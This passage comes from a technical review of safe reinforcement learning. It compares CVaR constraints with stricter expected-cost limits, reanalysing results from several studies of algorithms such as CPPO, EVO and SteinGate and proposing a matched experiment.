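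| CPO | 1.70 (25.1) | 1.46 (20.4) | 1.46 (0.31) | 0.015 (2,341) | 0.75 (4,574) |
| FOCOPS | 3.46 (16.3) | 2.46 (10.0) | 6.20 (−0.29) | 0.180 (3,223) | 0.67 (3,792) |
| WCSAC | 0.01 (−0.01) | 1.38 (−4.8) | 1.08 (−2.3) | 0.016 (3,129) | 4.44 (−195) |

BCPPO, CPPO and QR PPO had an average CVaR below the limit on every task. CPPO was the most dependable, because its reported averages and standard deviations are small enough that all 25 of its policies must have had a measured CVaR below the limit. At least one of BCPPO's five Goal1 policies exceeded the limit, because five values between 0 and 0.65 with an average of 0.173 cannot have the reported standard deviation of 0.361. By the same reasoning, at least one of QR PPO's Goal1 policies also exceeded it.

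The expected-cost methods look much worse on the three navigation tasks, but this is weak evidence about the value of a tail constraint. In eight of the nine cases, their average cost was also above 0.65, so they exceeded even the limit on the mean.

On Ant, the limit was too loose to matter. Every algorithm except WCSAC ended with a CVaR below a quarter of the limit. BCPPO's multiplier was almost always zero, so it was in effect ordinary PPO, but it earned 1,287 while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,943. The constraint cannot explain most of that gap, so the likely cause is differences in code and settings. Hou and colleagues implemented BCPPO, CPPO and QR PPO themselves and took the three expected-cost methods from the OmniSafe library. Part of the cost is a penalty for large actions, so a policy that has learned less may also look safer.

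On Hopper, which has the tightest limit, CPO's average CVaR was just below the limit, and its return was three times BCPPO's. CPO's return varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,353.

### What Hou and colleagues claim from the data

Hou and colleagues claim only that no other algorithm has both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. On Goal1, CPPO's average CVaR was less than a third of BCPPO's, so the claim holds there only because BCPPO's average return was 0.27 higher. Both returns had a standard deviation above 6. A user who cares about tail costs has good reason to choose CPPO on that task.

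BCPPO had better averages than its competitor on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three of these, against FOCOPS and WCSAC on Push1 and against WCSAC on Ant. The intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons.

They also list several problems with the experiment:

- Some Button1 and Push1 runs used PPO batches of 256 steps and others 1,024. BCPPO used one setting within each task, while CPPO and QR PPO used a mixture. These are also the only two tasks on which BCPPO had better averages than CPPO on both measures.
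- They did not retune the library algorithms for the artificial cost or try a range of limits.
- They cannot tell whether WCSAC's poor results come from its Gaussian critic, its reuse of old data or settings that did not suit the new cost.

The Hopper limit is 0.85 times the cost of one short PPO run, and the navigation limits came from earlier experiments. Different limits could also change which methods pass. On Goal1, for example, CPPO's average CVaR would meet a limit of 0.1, but BCPPO's would exceed it.

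### Three algorithms named CPPO

CPPO broke the limit in most runs of one study and in no runs of the other. However, the two studies ran different algorithms under that name, and neither was exactly the one Ying and colleagues published.

The original version constrains the lower tail of reward, with a floor that changes after every epoch. Tangri and Calliess's version caps the CVaR of undiscounted cost at a fixed value and adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller. Its constraint is much closer to the one most users want.

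The version from Hou and colleagues sets the threshold at a quantile of the collected trajectories' total costs instead of learning it. It multiplies the ordinary cost advantage by up to 1/ε = 20 in trajectories at or above the threshold and by zero in the rest. A separate setting caps the factor. Because this version uses advantages, it can penalize the individual steps that raised the expected cost, while the original penalizes every action in a bad episode equally. But the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the threshold affects the penalty only through the advantages.

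The CVaR constraint may also have limited the mean cost more than the tail in these experiments. Navigation episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and batches had 256 or 1,024 steps. If each batch came from a single simulated robot, it held roughly one episode, which would count as the worst case by default. The algorithm would then apply the same large factor to nearly every step and penalize ordinary cost heavily, which could explain why the policies were so cautious.

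These experiments therefore can't show whether "CPPO" keeps CVaR within its limit. The first study's failures are evidence against a Lagrangian CVaR penalty at ε = 0.02 with small batches, while the second study's successes are evidence that weighting the cost advantage can work at ε = 0.05 on an artificial cost.

### SteinGate and a second test of EVO

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested EVO, which fits a Pareto curve to high costs, alongside a new algorithm of the same name. SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. It then compares the batch of scaled costs with a reference distribution of acceptable costs, using the kernelized Stein discrepancy, a measure of mismatch that needs only sampled costs and the slope of the reference distribution's log density. If the estimated risk is low enough, SteinGate takes a CPO step to raise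 reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward and lowers cost.

Because SteinGate caps the costs, an episode slightly over the limit counts the same as one far over it. SteinGate therefore responds to how often violations happen, not how large they are, which makes it closer to a VaR method than a CVaR method.

The Stein discrepancy may have little effect on when SteinGate pursues reward. The default reference distribution puts about 11 per cent of episodes above half the cost limit, and the algorithm allows a risk of 10 per cent. If the risk function is a smooth step at half the limit, as the listed settings imply, the reference distribution alone exceeds the allowance, and any discrepancy only adds to the risk. SteinGate would then take reward steps only through an override, which applies when no episode in the batch broke the limit and at most about a tenth had costs above half of it.

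That rule worked well on most tasks tested. Chemingui and colleagues trained each algorithm for ten million steps with six seeds and a limit of 25. The table gives the percentage of episodes over the limit in the last fifth of training. The number in brackets is the average return of the episodes within the limit.

| | Point, goal | Car, goal | Point, circle | Car, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 74.2 (19.2) | 74.3 (22.9) | 22.5 (47.2) | 42.2 (18.2) |
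| Sauté | 43.7 (14.3) | 42.5 (17.5) | 0.8 (41.3) | 0.2 (14.3) |
| Simmer | 14.2 (12.3) | 30.2 (15.6) | 8.5 (40.8) | 2.3 (14.5) |
| EVO | 1.2 (3.7) | 0.3 (3.2) | 1.0 (44.3) | 0.5 (15.6) |
| SteinGate | 1.3 (9.8) | 0.2 (12.7) | 0.8 (46.2) | 0.3 (16.8) |

EVO's violation rates were about 1 per cent or less, so its safety margin evidently did not shrink to zero in these runs. SteinGate had about the same violation rates as EVO and a higher return on every task.

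The returns in brackets exclude every episode that broke the limit. CPO's return of 19.2 on the point robot's goal task therefore comes from only a quarter of its episodes, and those may have had easier layouts.

The experiment includes no CVaR-constrained algorithm, and the percentages don't determine CVaR. If SteinGate's violating episodes on the point robot's goal task had an average cost of 100, its CVaR at ε = 0.05 would be at least 26, just over the limit. Results were also less convincing at a stricter limit of 10, where SteinGate's average cost fluctuated around the limit and sometimes exceeded it. When the average is that close to the limit, violations are usually either common or large.

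EVO's low return on the goal tasks conflicts with its original paper, where Gao and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to CPO's. They do note that CPO exceeded the limit with the point robot. The released EVO code did not document nine settings, so Chemingui and colleagues took some from the paper's description, searched over the others and kept the combination that best balanced reward and cost. These settings may have made EVO more cautious than the version Gao and colleagues ran.

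### Where the studies agree and disagree

In every study that used real hazard costs, keeping the tail of the cost distribution low on goal-navigation tasks lowered returns. Canary, EVO and SteinGate all had few violations but low returns on these tasks. The loss in return was much smaller on the circle tasks, where SteinGate's return within the limit was 2 per cent below CPO's with the point robot and 8 per cent below with the car.

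Tetteh and Fleming suggest a reason. They found that policies could keep tail costs low only on tasks where episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. Safe episodes were frequent and earned high returns in simulated walking and running, but in navigation they either earned little or were too rare. They also varied the number of hazards on the point robot's goal task, using one seed and an off-policy algorithm. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, that cost reached 397 and the return fell to 7. A run with two hazards did not fit the pattern, so this evidence is only suggestive.

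Tetteh and Fleming got worse results than SteinGate did. They tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint on the same goal task, including a quantile critic, mostly with off-policy algorithms. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still cost more than about 130 on average. Only 1.3 per cent of SteinGate's episodes violated the limit, so those episodes would have to cost over 800 each for its tail to be that bad. The failure is therefore not inherent to the task. SteinGate trained for ten million steps, and Tetteh and Fleming's policies trained for at most a million.

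CPO's results on this task also differ sharply between the two studies. Tetteh and Fleming found a cautious policy with a return of 2.9 and an average cost of 19. In the longer runs by Chemingui and colleagues, CPO broke the limit in three-quarters of episodes and earned a far higher return in the rest. Training length may explain much of this difference too, because an agent that has not learned to reach goals has less reason to cross hazards.

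Lee and colleagues compared their modified-reward PPO with constrained PPO methods by citing results from another paper. They describe their method as the only one with strictly zero violations. CPO's results changed so much between two studies of the same task at the same limit that figures from separate experiments are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

Independent tests of EVO and CVaR-CPO reproduced only part of the original results. EVO again had few violations but lost most of its reward on the goal tasks. CVaR-CPO had satisfied its constraints in its designers' experiments. In the independent tests, it did fairly well on PointGoal but exceeded the allowance in every run on EcoAnt.

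## CVaR constraints compared with stricter expected-cost limits

A designer who wants fewer bad episodes could keep a mean-cost algorithm, such as CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, and lower its limit. Training then needs no estimate of the tail, and if costs cannot be negative, a low enough mean limit guarantees that any given CVaR limit is met. But the lower limit may also rule out safe policies.

### The mean limit that guarantees a CVaR limit

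Split the episodes into the worst fraction ε and the rest. The overall mean is the weighted average of the two groups:

E[C] = ε × CVaR + (1 − ε) × (mean cost of the rest)

If no episode has a negative cost, the last term is at least zero, so

CVaR ≤ E[C]/ε

A mean limit of εd therefore guarantees a CVaR limit of d, provided both limits use the same cost return, with the same discounting.

When ε is small, a mean-cost limit strict enough to guarantee the CVaR constraint also excludes policies whose CVaR is far below d. With d = 100 and ε = 0.02, the mean must be at most 2. A higher limit would not guarantee the constraint, because a policy that costs 500 in 0.4 per cent of episodes and nothing otherwise already has a CVaR of 100 with a mean of 2. But the limit of 2 also excludes a policy that costs 3 in every episode, although its CVaR is only 3.

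If every episode has an unavoidable cost of at least a, the same split allows a looser mean limit of εd + (1 − ε)a. For a robot that uses at least 60 units of battery per episode, the limit is 60.8 instead of 2.

At this ε, Canary's constraint gives the same guarantee by requiring the mean cost plus 7 standard deviations to stay within d. It accepts the policy that always costs 3 and rejects the one that costs 500 in 0.4 per cent of episodes, for which the sum is 223. Tangri and Calliess point out that such cautious substitutes help when estimates are wrong, because a policy that only appears to meet the substitute may still meet the real limit.

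### When a lower mean limit loses little

In practice, a developer can train with a mean limit other than εd, measure the CVaR of the resulting policy and adjust the limit. This works well if tail costs and the mean cost rise and fall together.

Suppose a robot chooses only how fast to move, and its cost is exponentially distributed at every speed, with a mean that grows with speed. At ε = 0.02, the CVaR is then 4.9 times the mean, so a policy trained to a mean of 30 has a CVaR of 147. To meet a CVaR limit of 100, the developer can lower the mean limit to 100/4.9, or about 20.4. The two limits accept exactly the same policies, so using the mean limit loses no reward. The guaranteed limit of 2 would have been about ten times stricter than necessary.

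### When it cannot substitute

As policies A and B showed, no mean limit can separate two policies with the same mean. Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from, with a CVaR limit of 100 at ε = 0.02:

| Policy | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: costs 1 in every episode | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady: costs 10 in every episode | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky: costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 500 |

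The CVaR limit selects the steady policy, while a mean limit of 10 or more selects the risky one. A lower mean limit excludes both the steady and risky policies, leaving the cautious policy, which has a reward of 3.

Letting the agent pick a policy at random for each episode reduces the gap. The best mixture within the CVaR limit combines the steady and risky policies and earns 8.4. Under a mean limit, the agent mixes the cautious and risky policies, because the risky policy earns more reward per unit of mean cost. The mean limit must then be about 2.8 to keep the CVaR within 100, and the mixture earns 4.4.

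The same thing can happen within one task if the agent's choices depend on past costs. In the earlier slow-or-fast example, the best policy under the CVaR limit of 10 goes fast only if the first step cost nothing. It has a mean cost of 5.5 and a reward of 0.9. Going fast with probability 0.9 regardless of the first step has the same mean cost and reward, but a CVaR of 14.5.

### How much reward the guaranteed limit can lose

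Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, study the same trade-off for a constraint that requires the agent to stay in a safe region for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Limiting the average number of unsafe steps per episode to δ guarantees this, just as limiting the mean cost to εd guarantees a CVaR limit.

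They bound the reward lost by using the stricter mean limit, assuming that the policy network can represent any policy. Their argument carries over to CVaR. A policy with CVaR ≤ d also has a mean of at most d, so the best reward under the CVaR limit lies between the best rewards under mean limits of εd and d. The best reward is a concave function of the mean limit when the agent can mix policies, so each further unit of allowed cost adds no more reward than the one before. This gives

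reward lost ≤ λ*(1 − ε)d

where λ* is the best multiplier at the strict limit εd, the reward that one more unit of mean cost would buy there. If λ* is small, the designer can use the strict mean limit and lose little.

The bound can be very loose. In the three-policy example with mixing, λ* is 0.78 at a mean limit of 2, so the bound is 76, but the actual loss is 4.6.

### Experiments with several mean limits

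No published study appears to lower a mean limit step by step and compare rewards at equal measured CVaR. Some experiments come close.

Kim and Oh acknowledge that methods with different kinds of constraint are hard to compare. They ran CPO and a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO) with mean limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 and reported the best result, while TRC had a CVaR limit of 0.025. They also plotted reward against total violations during training for all three limits on the point robot's task, where TRC had the best combination of high reward and few violations.

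Testing the baselines at more than one mean-cost limit is fairer than using a single limit, but it does not ensure that the algorithms have equal CVaR. With the point robot and the car, CPO's reported CVaR was more than twice TRC's, and Lagrangian TRPO's was higher still. A matched comparison would have lowered the baselines' limits until their CVaR reached TRC's, then compared reward alone. Kim and Oh's score instead combines reward with violations.

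At ε = 0.125, a mean limit of about 0.003 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 0.025, but even the strictest mean limit tested was higher than that. TRC also had much lower mean violation rates than CPO, so its lower CVaR could simply be the result of fewer violations overall. TRC's tail was in fact larger relative to its mean, with a CVaR about 5 to 8 times the mean, compared with about 3 to 4 times for CPO.

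Measuring the ratio of CVaR to mean cost once may not be enough to set the right mean limit. As violations become rarer, the remaining cost can concentrate in fewer episodes, which raises the ratio. The next mean limit then has to be stricter than one calculated from the first measurement.

Tetteh and Fleming found a similar pattern on the point robot's goal task. They trained five algorithms with a mean limit of 25, and measured CVaR at ε = 0.1 over 100 new episodes per policy:

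| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 2.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 2.4 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 2.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 4.2 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 7.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy, and the others are on-policy. CPO's mean cost was less than half of TRPO-Lagrangian's, yet its CVaR was higher, so a lower mean can go with a worse tail on this task. The rows are for different algorithms rather than different limits for one algorithm, so they do not show that lowering TRPO-Lagrangian's limit would raise its CVaR.

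Speed-limit tasks gave a different result. Tetteh and Fleming trained Lagrangian algorithms on HalfCheetah and Hopper with mean-cost limits below 25. The resulting policies had an average cost of 25 or less in the worst tenth of episodes without a collapse in return, although the comparison used only one seed. The cost is 1 for every step above a speed threshold, so a robot that learns to stay below it has almost no cost in any episode. The mean and tail costs then fall together, as in the exponential example.

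An ablation of their own off-policy algorithm suggests the same. The full version penalizes the average of the top 4 of 16 predicted cost quantiles, while one variant penalizes the average of all 16, which is the predicted mean. Both kept the CVaR within the limit of 25 on all three seeds of both tasks. On Hopper, where training lengths were equal, the mean-cost variant also earned more reward. But the full version's CVaR on Hopper was only 1.0, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty earns more reward when the CVaR reaches the limit.

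On navigation tasks with many hazards, none of the constraints that Tetteh and Fleming tested kept the CVaR within 25. But the algorithms that limited mean cost used the ordinary limit of 25, so the tests didn't measure the effect of a lower one.

### Experiments with a single limit

Most other comparisons give the mean and CVaR algorithms the same limit d. This favours the CVaR algorithm on safety, because a limit of d is stricter on CVaR than on the mean. Keswani and colleagues prove that in dual ascent, the CVaR estimate on any batch is at least as high as the mean, so it raises the multiplier at least as much or lowers it no more. Fewer violations at the same d may therefore result from a larger penalty rather than from focusing on the tail.

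Hou and colleagues found that 18 of 175 policies had a mean cost within the limit but an empirical CVaR above it. This confirms that a mean limit of d does not guarantee a CVaR of at most d, but it does not show that a lower mean limit would have failed. The 175 policies also include those from tail-aware algorithms, so the 18 are not all failures of mean limits.

Their averages suggest that the answer differs between tasks. With PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, the mean cost per step was 0.089 and the CVaR was 0.099, 11 per cent higher. On Push1, the mean was 0.435, within the limit of 0.65, but the CVaR was 1.332. If the ratio stayed the same, a mean limit of about 0.21 would keep the CVaR on Push1 within 0.65, while the mean limit that guarantees this at ε = 0.05 is 0.0325. Each CVaR is the largest of 20 test costs, so these ratios are rough.

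A more surprising result comes from an appendix to *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023), which compares PPO-Lagrangian with a version of PPO that has a Gaussian CVaR constraint at ε = 0.5. The CVaR version earned more reward at a lower cost in both environments tested.

At ε = 0.5, the Gaussian formula for CVaR is the mean cost plus 0.80 standard deviations. If the limit is 18 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean has to be at most 10. The constraint limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, so it is closer to a mean limit with a safety margin than to a limit on rare disasters.

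A stricter constraint also cannot raise the best achievable reward, because every policy that meets the Gaussian limit also meets a mean limit with the same d. The extra reward must have come from the training process, perhaps because the stricter constraint kept the agent away from policies that were hard to improve. PPO-Lagrangian with a lower limit might have had the same benefit, but Hoang and colleagues did not include that comparison.

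### A matched comparison for a different constraint

Chen and colleagues compared rewards at the same measured probability of staying safe. Their agent had to reach a goal in a square area with five obstacles. They trained policies with a range of penalty weights, using either the probability that the whole episode is safe or the average number of safe steps. They then ran each policy for 500 episodes and plotted its return against the share of episodes that were safe throughout.

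Return fell as safety rose under both penalties, but the probability penalty generally gave a higher return at the same level of safety. The result was similar in a second version of the task with one obstacle and a less flexible policy.

This is good evidence that penalizing the quantity a designer cares about can beat penalizing an average more heavily. The result does not carry over directly to CVaR, because a safety probability ignores how bad an unsafe episode is. It counts one step in an obstacle the same as twenty, while an average counts twenty steps as twenty times worse. Like the average, CVaR depends on the size of the cost, so it may gain less over the average than a safety probability does.

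Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on two Safety Gym tasks, where the probability method had higher return and safety. On the car task, its return was 14.6 with 99 per cent safety, compared with 7.9 and 89 per cent for a mean-limited method. But the two methods used different learning algorithms, so the constraint may not explain the difference.

### The case for each kind of limit

Expected-cost limits are easier to train with than CVaR constraints because the mean estimate is usually less noisy and an ordinary cost critic is enough. They also have no tail fraction or threshold variable to tune during training. The developer still has to measure the CVaR, but only for finished policies, which takes much less sampling than collecting thousands of episodes for every update.

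A strict expected-cost limit loses its advantage of lower noise when nearly all the cost comes from rare disasters, because it then has the same shortage of useful episodes as a CVaR limit. For the policy that costs 500 in 0.4 per cent of episodes, 92 per cent of 20-episode batches contain no disaster and give an estimated mean cost of 0. In the other 8 per cent, the estimate is at least 25, against a limit of 2.

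A CVaR limit lets the designer set the percentile and the cost directly, without relying on a ratio measured in advance that may change with the policy or the environment. In practice, this control depends on the accuracy of the CVaR estimate, and many trained policies fail to meet their limit. EVO is a compromise that lowers an expected-cost limit by a margin fitted to past costs.

A sensible approach is to start with an expected-cost limit and measure CVaR while lowering it. If CVaR falls along with the mean cost and reward does not drop much, there is little reason to add a tail estimator. If CVaR stays high while reward falls, a CVaR constraint is worth trying.

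### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train the same PPO or trust-region implementation separately with a CVaR constraint and with an expected-cost constraint, changing nothing else. For a target CVaR of 25 at ε = 0.05, the expected-cost limits could be 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1.25, the last of which guarantees the target if the policy meets it. The CVaR version would also need several limits, because trained policies often miss the limit they were given, so a single setting might not produce a CVaR of 25. Both versions should get the same number of training steps and the same amount of tuning.

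The tasks should include one where the mean and tail of the cost rise together, such as driving under a speed limit, and one where the agent can choose between a steady cost and a rare, large one with the same mean. A standard navigation task would show which case is more typical. If the CVaR constraint earned no more reward than the stricter expected-cost limit even when the agent had that choice, errors in the tail estimates would be the likely reason.

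The researchers would then run each trained policy for 1,000 new episodes, or more where disasters are rare. They would plot reward against measured CVaR for both constraints and compare the rewards at equal CVaR, with error bars that include the variation between training seeds.

Training with two constraints at five limits each, on three tasks with ten seeds, would take 300 runs, compared with the 175 Hou and colleagues ran. With a million training steps per run and up to 1,000 steps per episode, testing would take about as many simulated steps as training.
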